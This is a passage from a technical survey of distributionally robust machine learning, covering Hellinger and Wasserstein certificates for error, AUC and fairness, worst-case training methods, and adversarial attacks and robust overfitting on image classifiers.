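| Data | Model | Certified scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | EfficientNet-B7 | Error rate, Jensen–Shannon loss |
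| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | DenseNet-121 | Error rate, Jensen–Shannon loss |
| Yelp, 2,000 reviews | BERT | Error rate, Jensen–Shannon loss |
| SNLI, 10,000 pairs of sentences | DeBERTa | Error rate, Jensen–Shannon loss |
| ImageNet, water ouzels (a bird) and stoves only | ResNet-152 | AUC |
| CIFAR-10, birds and horses only | ResNet-110 | AUC |

Every certificate holds with 99% confidence and consists of an upper and a lower curve, plotted against the Hellinger radius. Weber and colleagues describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate for a problem of that size, though an upper bound on error only has to be below 100% to be non-vacuous. For a classifier with 16% error, the two-angle formula gives an upper bound of 28% at a radius of 0.1, 41% at 0.2 and 82% at 0.5, before any allowance for sampling error.

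If the plotted curves use the printed sampling formula, which is missing a term, their upper limits on the error rate are too low by about 1.6 percentage points for SNLI and 3.6 for Yelp.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, applied the same bound to text generation, with a formula that includes the missing term. They tested Llama-2-7b, a language model given relevant examples from a large document collection with each request. The risk was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 for overlap with a reference text. They created shifts by reweighting the test examples, so they could calculate the Hellinger distance from the weights. On four datasets, with 15 retrieved examples per request and a confidence level of 90%, the bound stayed above the measured risk. The bound rose roughly linearly with the radius and remained non-trivial up to a radius of 0.2.

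The theorem in *C-RAG* is worded as a limit on the risk of a single answer, but the method can only limit the average.

### Certifying AUC

AUC is an average over pairs, each consisting of one positive and one negative example. Changing how common the two classes are does not affect it, so only changes within each class matter. Suppose each class's inputs shift by a Hellinger distance of at most ρ. The two members of a pair are independent, so the inner products for the two classes multiply, and

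$$1-H^2_{\text{pair}} \;\ge\; (1-\rho^2)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad H_{\text{pair}} \le \rho\sqrt{2-\rho^2}.$$

Weber and colleagues insert this larger radius into the lower bound on an expected score. For an AUC of $A$, the result is

$$\big(\sqrt A\,\cos\phi'-\sqrt{1-A}\,\sin\phi'\big)^2,\qquad \cos\phi' = (1-\rho^2)^2.$$

For a model with an AUC of 0.95, the bound guarantees an AUC of at least 0.83 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.66 at ρ = 0.2. From about ρ = 0.28 onwards, the guarantee is below 0.5, the AUC of a model that ranks patients at random.

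Sampling error also needs more care here, because pairs that share an image are not independent. A thousand positive and a thousand negative images form a million pairs, but using each image only once gives 1,000 independent pairs. The auditor should base a simple Hoeffding bound on that number.

### Why observed losses fall below the certificate

To compare the bounds with actual losses, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They made some classes rarer, removed others and added classes the model had never seen. The upper and lower bounds were valid, but a clear gap separated them from the observed losses.

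One reason is that random shifts seldom produce the worst case. For the classifier with 5% error, a shift of 0.2 reaches the 23.8% certificate only if it makes the mistakes 4.75 times as common, and class frequencies drawn at random aren't chosen to do this.

The certificate would usually exceed the actual error even under the worst possible change in class frequencies, because the Hellinger ball also contains every other kind of shift. For a model with 5% error on ten equally common classes, removing one class is a shift of 0.23, for which the certificate is 27%. But the error rate can rise to at most 5.6%, and only if the model made no mistakes on the removed class.

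The certificates were much tighter in an experiment with coloured MNIST digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red. The model learned to tell the two groups apart perfectly, but it relied on colour and failed when the colours were swapped. Weber and colleagues then mixed a share γ of the original data with a share 1 − γ of the swapped data. Since the two kinds of data never overlap, $H^2 = 1-\sqrt\gamma$, as in the earlier mixture formula.

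The certificate is close to the actual error because adding new data on which the model always fails is the worst case for an error-free model. If the model gets every colour-swapped digit wrong, the certificate and the actual error are both 1 − γ, or 10% at γ = 0.9. An ordinary change of hospital or camera may raise the error far less at the same Hellinger distance.

### When only the class frequencies change

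Under label shift, each class's inputs keep the same distribution and only the class frequencies change, from $p_y$ to $q_y$. The density ratio at a data point then depends only on its label, so the Hellinger distance between the full distributions reduces to a distance between two short lists of frequencies:

$$H^2(P,Q) = 1-\sum_y\sqrt{p_y\,q_y}.$$

Suppose 10% of hospital A's slides contain a tumour. A classifier misses 14% of the tumours and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy slides, so its overall error is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%. At another hospital, 30% of the slides contain a tumour. The distance is

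$$H = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.1\times0.3}-\sqrt{0.9\times0.7}} \approx 0.18,$$

and the error there is 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 4% = 7%. The general certificate at this radius is about 22%.

If the auditor knows that only the class frequencies will change, the worst case comes directly from the two error rates. The adversary makes tumours as common as the radius allows. With two classes, the angles add as in the two-angle formula, so the largest possible tumour share is $\sin^2(\beta + \theta)$, where $\sin^2\beta$ is the original 10% share and $\theta$ is the angle of the shift.

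| Radius | Largest tumour share | Worst error under label shift | General certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 8.6% | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 11.5% | 66.0% |

However large the radius, the error under label shift can't exceed 14%, because that is the error rate on the harder class.

For more than two classes, the exact Hellinger formula still applies, with each class's error rate $e_y$ in place of the individual losses:

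$$\min_{a\,\ge\,\max_y e_y}\Big\{a-\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{\sum_y p_y/(a-e_y)}\Big\}.$$

This covers only the classes in the sum. To allow for unseen classes, the auditor has to restrict $a$ to values of at least 1, since the model may get every example of a new class wrong.

The tighter bound also requires more data, because the auditor must estimate an error rate for each class. Suppose the sample has 1,000 tumour slides and 9,000 healthy ones, and the 10% tumour share is known exactly. At 99% confidence, the allowance for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality raises the two error rates to 19.1% and 5.7%. The certificate at a radius of 0.2 then rises from 7.2% to 10.1%, still far below the general certificate, which is 26.6% with its own allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 classes and 50 images in each, the same method would add 34 percentage points to every class's error rate. The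 general bound works better with many small classes because it requires only the overall error rate.

The calculation works for any division of the data into parts whose distributions stay the same. Hospital B has more dark slides than hospital A, and at B's distance of 0.39 from A, the general certificate bounded the error rate at about 50%. If pale slides look the same at both hospitals, and so do dark ones, the worst change in proportions at that distance makes 60% of the slides dark. The certificate then falls to 20%, which is B's actual error rate.

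### When only the inputs change

Weber and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, where the probability of each label for a given input stays fixed, the Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels equals the distance between the input distributions alone. In principle, an auditor could therefore estimate it from hospital B's unlabelled slides, but Weber and colleagues regard reliable estimation from realistic data as a largely open problem.

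This reduction may help to measure the shift, but it often doesn't tighten the bound. If every input has only one correct label, the most harmful reweighting in the general problem is itself a covariate shift, because it only raises the frequency of inputs the model gets wrong. The worst-case error for the classifier with 5% error then stays at 23.8% at a radius of 0.2.

A tighter bound is possible only where labels are uncertain. Let $r(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ over the labels that $x$ can have. In the exact formula, $r(x)$ replaces the loss. If experts disagree on every slide, so that the model has a 5% chance of being wrong on each one, its error rate stays at 5% however the slides are reweighted. $r(x)$ is hard to estimate because most datasets have one label per input.

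Unlike the Hellinger bound, a Wasserstein certificate for covariate shift would require $r$ to change slowly from one input to the next. The theorem of Gokavarapu and colleagues is missing this condition.

### Dividing the data by group and label

In their 2022 work on fairness, Kang and colleagues use known structure in a more ambitious way. They divide the data into cells by a sensitive attribute $s$, such as sex, and a label $y$, such as high or low income. If cell $i$ has weight $p_i$ under $P$ and $q_i$ under $Q$, and $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions inside it, then

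$$1-H^2(P,Q) = \sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}\,\big(1-H^2(P_i,Q_i)\big).$$

The formula splits one Hellinger budget between changing the cells' weights and changing the data inside them.

The goal is to bound the model's loss on a nearby fair distribution, meaning one in which each label makes up the same proportion of every group. The weight of the cell for group $s$ and label $y$ is then the group's share times the label's share, $q_{s,y} = k_s r_y$. On such a distribution, a model can satisfy both demographic parity, which requires it to give positive predictions equally often in every group, and equalised odds, which requires this separately for each true label.

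A fair distribution may not exist within the chosen radius. Suppose half the population are men, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. The nearest fair distribution gives both groups a rate of 19% and lies at a Hellinger distance of 0.091 from this one, so at a radius of 0.05 there would be nothing to certify.

Kang and colleagues distinguish two settings. In sensitive shifting, the cells' weights may change but the data inside each cell keep their distribution. The expected loss in each cell, $E_{s,y}$, is then fixed, and the certificate is the solution of

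$$\max_{k,\,r}\ \sum_{s,y}k_s r_y E_{s,y}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,k_s r_y}\;\ge\;1-\rho^2,$$

where the $k_s$ and the $r_y$ are non-negative and each set adds up to 1.

They state that this problem is convex, but their proof shows only that the set of permitted weights is convex. They treat the objective as linear, although it multiplies $k_s$ by $r_y$. If a model errs mainly on low-income men and high-income women, for example, the loss may have one peak where low-income men are common and another where high-income women are. A solver that stops at the lower peak returns a value too small to be a valid certificate. With two groups and two labels, an auditor can easily avoid this by searching over a single number, because the objective is linear in $r$ for a fixed $k$.

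In general shifting, the data inside the cells may change too. Kang and colleagues apply the Gram-matrix bound to each cell and divide the possible values of $k$ and $r$ into small intervals. Within each combination of intervals, they round the weights in the direction that increases the loss, which makes the problem convex. They then take the largest of the results. With two groups, two labels and intervals of width 0.005, there are 40,000 such problems. The computation required doesn't depend on the size of the network.

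### What the fairness certificates achieved

The experiments used small ReLU networks on six datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Compas | Reoffending within two years | Race |
| Health | Ten-year mortality, from a medical index | Age |
| Lawschool | Passing an exam | Race |
| Crime | Violent crime above the median in a community | Race |
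| German | Good or bad credit risk | Sex |

For each setting, Kang and colleagues generated 30,000 random fair distributions and compared the losses on them with the certificate. Under sensitive shifting, the certificate was usually close to the highest losses they found. With two groups and two labels, a random search only has to cover two numbers, so it can come near the worst case.

The gap was larger under general shifting. The paper attributes this to the Gram-matrix bound, which it says is not guaranteed to be tight. For error rates, though, that bound is exact in every cell where the model makes some mistakes. The test distributions are a more likely cause. They mixed in records with altered attributes, which were not chosen to make the model fail, so much of the new data may have been easy for it.

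On Adult, they report the certified error rates as numbers. The last column below applies the two-angle formula to the model's overall error of 14.8% and ignores fairness altogether:

| Radius | Sensitive shifting | General shifting | Two-angle formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 27.4% | 26.1% |
| 0.2 | 24.3% | 41.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| 0.4 | 34.9% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
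| 0.5 | 39.7% | 82.8% | 80.8% |

Knowing that only the proportions of the cells will change reduces the certificate by a third at a radius of 0.1 and by more than half at 0.5. The fairness requirement alone did not tighten the certificate. The general-shifting certificates are one to two points above the simple formula, even though the requirement removes distributions from the ball and so cannot raise the true worst case. Rounding the weights probably explains most of this gap. An auditor could use whichever bound is lower.

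The same experiment included a hypothetical model with 14.8% error in every cell. Under sensitive shifting, its certificate is 14.8% at every radius, which clearly distinguishes it from the real model. Under general shifting, the two models' certificates differ by less than one percentage point (26.6% against 27.4% at a radius of 0.1). Almost all of the bound under general shifting comes from changes inside the cells, and it carries little information about fairness.

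Kang and colleagues also tested a limit on how unequal the groups' sizes may become, which tightened the certificates further. They prove that if the error in every cell is at most ε under a fair distribution, the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds are at most ε too. But the certificate limits only the average error over all cells, so it does not show that either gap is at most ε.

### Keeping the proportions fixed and moving the features

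*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) audits fairness with a Wasserstein ball and makes almost the opposite assumption to sensitive shifting. It gives any change to a person's group or label an infinite transport cost, so the proportion of people with each combination of group and label stays fixed and only the other features can move. The ball therefore excludes a change in the proportion of women with high incomes, whatever its radius, but can include a rise in everyone's recorded debts. Sensitive shifting allows the first change but not the second.

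They bound the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, where the rates may be calculated only over people with a given true label. To find the largest gap, the adversary moves people across the decision boundary, starting with those whose changed decisions widen the gap most for the distance moved. Small groups are harder to certify because one changed decision moves the rate by 5 percentage points in a group of 20 people, but by only 1.25 in a group of 80. If every person may move by up to δ, 1% of the population lies within δ of the boundary, and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the simplest version of their bound allows the gap to grow by 20 percentage points.

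For a finite sample, sorting the people by gain per unit of transport cost solves the problem exactly once their distances to the boundary are known. Finding those distances is harder. Ehyaei and colleagues use a Newton-type search, which may converge to a point that is not the nearest if the boundary is curved. Overestimating a distance makes the worst-case gap seem too small, so the result is a certificate only if the distances are correct or underestimated.

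They first showed how unstable ordinary fairness scores are by recomputing them on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. They then trained a support vector machine on each of 10,000 such samples from HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit, and calculated the worst-case gap for a second-order radius of 0.01. This usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset. Because the samples came from that same dataset, the experiment tested protection against sampling error but not against a later shift.

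*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) proposes a more targeted check for black-box models. The tester chooses a plausible change, such as higher debt-to-income ratios among loan applicants or an older patient population, and limits its overall Wasserstein distance. The test shows how the model responds to that change, but it gives no upper bound for other shifts of the same size.

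## Does training against the worst-case distribution produce a more robust model?

Certification assesses a model after training. Robust training uses the worst-case loss as the training objective, in the hope that the model will perform better when the data shift. For neural networks, much of this work goes back to an algorithm that Sinha and colleagues proposed in 2017, which minimises the average penalised loss $\varphi_\gamma$ over the training data.

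### The penalised training algorithm

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a data point $z_0$ from the training set.
2. Starting at $z_0$, use gradient ascent to find a point $\hat z$ where $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$ is as high as possible. The adversary can change the input but not the label.
3. Update the model as if $\hat z$ were the training example: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\hat z)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

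The update ignores the dependence of $\hat z$ on θ. This is valid because $\hat z$ is at a peak of the penalised loss, so moving it slightly doesn't change that loss to first order. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ at $\hat z$ therefore equals the gradient of $\varphi_\gamma$ at $z_0$.

Training against the worst-case distribution shrinks the coefficient in a simple regression with two data points. Both points have input 2, and their labels are 3 and 1. The model predicts $\theta x$ with squared-error loss, so ordinary training gives θ = 1. With γ = 6, the adversary moves the first input to 1.8 and the second to 2.2, which raises both absolute errors from 1 to 1.2. The gradients in θ were −4 and 4 at the original points. At the moved points they are −4.32 and 5.28, so they no longer cancel, and θ falls to about 0.95. The smaller coefficient makes the prediction less sensitive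 to changes in the input.

Too large a radius makes the model useless. If we fix a radius in this example instead of a penalty, the best coefficient is exactly zero once the allowed average squared distance reaches 3.2. Stefansson and colleagues prove that for linear regression with squared error in general, the model with the lowest worst-case risk ignores its inputs when the radius is large enough.

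For neural networks, Sinha and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the gradients of the loss, in both θ and $z$, change at a limited rate. Let $L'$ be the limit for the gradient in $z$. The theorem requires γ to exceed $L'$, which is stricter than the $L'/2$ that squared distance needs for a single peak. Write $F(\theta)$ for the average of $\varphi_\gamma$, and suppose each search ends within τ of the highest penalised loss. After $T$ steps of a suitable constant size,

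$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\varphi\Delta_F}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L'}\,\tau.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, $\Delta_F$ is how far $F$ starts above its minimum, $L_\varphi$ bounds how fast the gradient of $F$ changes, and $L_{\theta z}$ bounds how fast the gradient with respect to θ changes as the data point moves. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term. The second term comes from searching inexactly for $\hat z$ and does not shrink with more steps. As γ falls towards $L'$, which allows a stronger adversary, both terms grow without limit.

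The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. The model may still end up at a poor local minimum, and the theorem doesn't cover accuracy on new data. It also doesn't apply to ReLU networks, so Sinha and colleagues used ELUs, a smooth alternative.

### The MNIST results

Sinha and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane, where the label depended on distance from the origin and 70% of the points belonged to the inner class. Robust training pushed the decision boundary outwards, because an adversary can do more damage by moving points from the larger class. The boundary was correctly symmetric around the origin with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs.

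An experiment on MNIST compared distributionally robust training with ordinary training and three existing forms of adversarial training, allowing all the adversarial methods to perturb the data by the same amount. All five networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Distributionally robust training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the other adversarial methods, because each update first requires a search for worst-case perturbations (15 gradient steps in this experiment).

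All the adversarially trained networks beat the ordinary one under attack. The new method matched or beat the others when the changes to the digits were too small to notice, but did worse than them when the changes were large. This fits the theory, since large changes require a small γ, for which the search loses its guarantee.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. MNIST is an easy problem, and most of the comparison used attacks with the same perturbation limit for every image. In 2023, Bai and colleagues complained that papers often justified their training method with a distributional adversary and then tested it against a pointwise one. Sinha and colleagues also measured how far their own penalised adversary moved the test digits at a given penalty strength. The distances differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and were smallest for theirs, but their network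 had been trained against this same adversary.

### Attacks and training with an average budget

Bai and colleagues built an attack that divides an average budget among the images, and tested it on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist adversarial examples. The networks' average accuracy was 57.7% when an attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and 45.5% when 8/255 limited the root-mean-square change across images. With Euclidean distance and a budget of ½, switching from the per-image limit to the root-mean-square limit lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 61.7%.

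The attack did not work when it maximised cross-entropy. Accuracy under the 8/255 average budget was 61.3%, which made the more flexible adversary appear weaker than the pointwise one. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the network has misclassified an image, so the attack used some of its budget on images that were already wrong. The successful version used a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and set this loss to zero for every misclassified image.

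Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods but left them untested. Two years later, the same four researchers, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), tested a version in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They took five RobustBench networks and trained them for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their objective has two parts:

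$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\big]+6\,\sup\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),f(x'))\big].$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the network's prediction, and $x'$ is an altered version of $x$. The supremum covers all alterations within a second-order Wasserstein budget of 8/255. The first term rewards accuracy on the original images, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack. If each image had its own budget, the objective would be that of TRADES, an established method from 2019.

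An average budget is awkward to use in training because the network processes 512 images at a time, but the best way to divide the budget depends on the whole training set. At each update, Bai and colleagues therefore estimated the training set's root-mean-square gradient length from a random tenth of its images. A batch with gradients twice as long received twice the budget.

The table shows accuracy before and after this extra training. The pointwise and average-budget attacks both used a radius of 8/255.

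| Data used in original training | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Average-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (with data filtering) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
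| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

All five networks became more accurate under the average-budget attack, by 1 to 10 points. Under pointwise attacks, accuracy rose for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 but fell for the other three, although the paper's abstract describes pointwise robustness as maintained. All five lost accuracy on unaltered images.

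The table gives the best of eight training settings for each network, and results varied widely between settings. For the 200-epoch network, retraining only the last layer gave the result above. Retraining every layer with a high learning rate cut its accuracy to 64% or less on unaltered images and to 19% under the average-budget attack.

A bigger problem is that training and testing used the same kind of attack. A network can learn to defeat one attack while remaining vulnerable to a better one. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) have since built a better attack, described in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, the rewritten version of their paper on the slopes of ReLU networks. For each image, the attack follows the gradient towards several wrong classes until the network makes a mistake, then repeatedly halves the distance to find a misclassified image as close as possible to the original.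 A linear programme then divides the budget among the images.

Le and colleagues tested 18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. With a second-order budget, no other attack lowered any network's accuracy further than the new one. The two original networks trained on synthetic images, which were among the 18, had accuracies of 51.0% and 52.3% under the attack of Bai and colleagues, but 35.2% and 34.7% under the new one. These drops of 16 to 18 points are much larger than the 4 to 5 points gained from the extra training. Le and colleagues did not test the networks after that training, so we can't tell whether the gains would survive the new attack.

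### Robust overfitting

Robust training also has to work on images the network has not seen. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average distance their adversary moves the training data approaches the average for the whole population as the sample grows. The difference is at most of order $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of training images. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training images, so the bound allows a large difference.

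In adversarial training, accuracy under attack on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines for the rest of training. Leslie Rice and co-authors described this decline, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it also occurs in Wasserstein training, in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

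They blame sampling error, and add a second adversary to account for it. The first adversary moves the training data within a Wasserstein radius ε to give a distribution $Q'$. The second reweights the moved data to any $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le\eta$. The algorithm alters the images in a batch, then solves a small convex problem to find the weights that give the highest average loss. An image with loss $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to $1/(a-\ell)$ for some constant $a$, which rises more gently with loss than the $1/(a-\ell)^2$ of a Hellinger ball. With their default η of 0.1, if half the altered images have a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, the high-loss half receives 71% of the weight.

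The table shows their results for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. The attack was pointwise and used 10 steps with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack, after 200 epochs | Under attack, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.8% | 45.2% | 52.9% |
| Wasserstein training | 83.9% | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| Wasserstein training with reweighting | 83.3% | 48.6% | 52.0% |

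Reweighting halves the decline in robustness from the best epoch to the last, so it helps when training runs too long. But standard training at its best epoch produces a more robust network than reweighting does at any epoch. An engineer who uses separate validation images to stop standard training near its peak would therefore get the better network and save most of the computing time. Standard training is also more robust at its best epoch for a larger network on CIFAR-10 (55.6% against 53.9%) and, narrowly, on CIFAR-100 (29.4% against 29.0%).

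The finished networks keep their ranking under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. Accuracy at 8/255 was 41.6% for standard training, 42.8% for Wasserstein training and 44.1% with reweighting. At 4/255, the three were within one percentage point. Raising η to 0.2 reduced overfitting further but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 80.4%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the training loss is an upper bound on the true loss with a probability of at least

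$$1-e^{-\eta n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the data space, and δ is roughly half of ε for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They argue that $m$ is manageable because real images have few effective dimensions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. This is far too optimistic. With 50,000 images, η = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the bound is informative only if $m$ is below about 900. Covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes about $10^{39}$ such balls. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

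### Free reweighting gives the same ranking as ordinary error

For Hellinger balls and 0–1 loss, the worst-case error rate is $\sin^2(\alpha+\phi)$, where $\sin^2\alpha$ is the ordinary error rate and $\phi$ is the angle of the shift. The worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate until it reaches 100%. Up to that point, ranking models by either rate gives the same order, whatever the radius. Minimising the worst-case error rate directly would therefore give the same model as minimising the ordinary error rate, and better searches or more data would not change this.

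Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove a general version in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, for adversaries that reweight the training distribution within an f-divergence ball. For 0–1 loss, suppose the adversary gives some misclassified slides more extra weight than others. It could spread the extra weight evenly among them without changing the error rate, and because $f$ is convex, this would not increase the divergence. The same holds for the correctly classified slides. So the worst case depends only on how many slides the model gets wrong, not on which kind.

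A model with a higher ordinary error rate never has a lower worst-case error rate. Suppose one model has 5% error, another has 6%, and the adversary can raise the first model's error to 20%. Raising error from 6% to 20% takes a smaller shift than raising it from 5% to 20%, so the adversary can raise the second model's error to at least 20% as well.

Hu and colleagues also cover the smoother losses that engineers train on, such as cross-entropy. If the model can be any function of its input then, under suitable assumptions, some model that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises ordinary classification error. Robust training can still make a difference, because a real model is less flexible and a small ball penalises the variance of the loss, which can help when data are scarce. But this result undermines the main reason for using such a ball, which was to get a classifier that handles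 shifted data better than an ordinary one.

Free reweighting can also do harm, because the examples with the highest losses often include mistakes in the data. Suppose a model classifies every slide correctly, but 1% of the recorded labels are wrong. At a Hellinger radius of 0.2, the adversary gives that 1% of slides 14% of the weight, so training pushes the model to reproduce the wrong labels. *DORO* (2021) modifies the worst-case loss to keep the model from fitting outliers. It reports better and more stable results on large datasets, both for the χ²-divergence and for conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the fraction of the data with the highest losses.

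Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the losses used in classification and to the huge variety of shifts in the ball. Their remedy is to allow fewer shifts. Suppose the adversary has to reweight whole groups of slides. Classifier A is the one from hospital A, with 2% error on pale slides and 32% on dark ones. Classifier B errs on 5% of pale slides and 10% of dark ones, for an overall error of 5.5% at the same hospital. At a Hellinger radius of 0.2, the two kinds of adversary rank the classifiers differently:

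| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Worst case, any reweighting | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Worst case, only the share of dark slides changes | 11.7% | 6.6% |

An adversary that can only change the share of dark slides can raise A's error rate only because A's mistakes are mostly on those slides, whereas one that can pick out individual mistakes doesn't need that pattern. Restricting the adversary in this way changes which model is best, so robust training can help.

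Worst-case training can still fail to make large networks more robust. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to minimise the highest average loss among groups chosen in advance. Every network that fits the training examples perfectly has zero loss in every group, so all such networks score equally on this objective, even though they may differ widely on new members of a small group. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needs regularisation to avoid this problem.

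### Cross-entropy can favour the less robust model

This equivalence does not hold for Wasserstein balls, even without groups, because the worst-case error rate depends on how close the data lie to the decision boundary. Two classifiers that make no errors on the reference distribution can therefore have very different worst-case error rates. But gradient descent cannot minimise an error rate directly, because almost every small change in the parameters leaves the rate unchanged. Training uses a surrogate loss instead, usually cross-entropy, and the classifier with the lower surrogate loss can have the higher worst-case error rate.

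In an example with a single data point, two classes and a first-order ball of radius ε, model B gives the right class a probability of 51% on every possible input. Its accuracy is therefore 100% under every distribution in the ball, and its cross-entropy is always −ln 0.51 ≈ 0.673.

Model A assigns the correct class a probability of 99.9% for inputs within 1.11ε of the data point and 49% for inputs farther away. The adversary has a transport budget of ε, so it can move 90% of the mass to the region where A is wrong (0.9 × 1.11ε ≈ ε). This reduces A's accuracy to 10% in the worst case. A's cross-entropy is 0.713 where it is wrong and almost zero elsewhere, so its worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.9 × 0.713 = 0.642.

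| | Worst-case accuracy | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.642 |
| Model B | 100% | 0.673 |

Training on worst-case cross-entropy would select A, because A is very confident where it is right and wrong by only a small margin elsewhere. Cross-entropy is nearly the same for a barely right answer as for a barely wrong one, but much lower for a confident right answer.

The example also works without A's sudden jump. If A's cross-entropy rises linearly from zero to 0.713 over the same distance, the worst-case value is still 0.642, and the worst-case accuracy is about 7%.

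Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur at every positive radius and for every order of the Wasserstein distance. The preferred model's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero while the other model has perfect accuracy throughout the ball. The theorem covers cross-entropy and the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. The reversals remain even when both worst cases are calculated exactly, so they do not come from imperfect searches.

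A second theorem identifies the losses that always rank models correctly. Suppose a loss must agree with worst-case error for every finite dataset, every radius and every pair of models. It must then have the form

$$\ell = b_y + a\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer is wrong}\},\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ may depend only on the true label. This is the 0–1 loss up to a change of scale, so no loss that rewards extra confidence in a right answer qualifies. The loss that Bai and colleagues designed for their attack fails too. It is flat for wrong answers, but among right answers it still varies with the margin.

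The theorems allow any function as a model and any dataset, so they show that cross-entropy can mislead, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Le and colleagues compared one network with eight others on the CIFAR-10 test images. They report one case, with budgets of order 1, 2 and infinity, in which the network that was more accurate under attack also had the higher cross-entropy under attack. They estimated both quantities with their own attack, which gives only lower bounds on the worst cases.

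They also looked for extreme reversals between trained networks, using a single photograph as the whole reference distribution. For each of the eight pairs, they found an unaltered image that the first network misclassified and the second classified correctly, even though the first had the lower cross-entropy on it. The second network also correctly classified every altered version that the search produced. They selected these images to show a reversal, so the examples are not evidence of how common reversals are.

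Cross-entropy is still useful for finding damaging changes because it has a gradient to follow. Le and colleagues compare the finished models by counting errors, and they divide the adversary's budget to cause as many errors as possible.

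## Which ambiguity set suits a given shift, and how large should it be?

Certification and robust training both require the analyst to choose an ambiguity set, which defines the kind and size of change the adversary may make to the data. The right kind depends on how the new data will differ from the old, and the right size depends on evidence about how large that difference will be.

### Matching the set to the shift

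A Hellinger ball suits a shift in which tumours or dark slides become more common but each kind of slide looks the same as before, especially if the ball allows changes only in the weights of classes or groups. A Wasserstein ball suits this shift badly. If the distance between healthy and tumour slides is set to infinity, the ball excludes any change in the share of tumours, and if the distance is finite, somebody has to choose it.

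Sensor noise, different lighting and deliberate tampering change the inputs themselves, so a Wasserstein ball is the natural choice. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a Wasserstein ball of order infinity for measurement noise with a known limit, using that limit as the radius, and one of order 2 for samples from a shifted population. For data with outliers, it suggests a total variation ball whose radius reflects the fraction of outliers.

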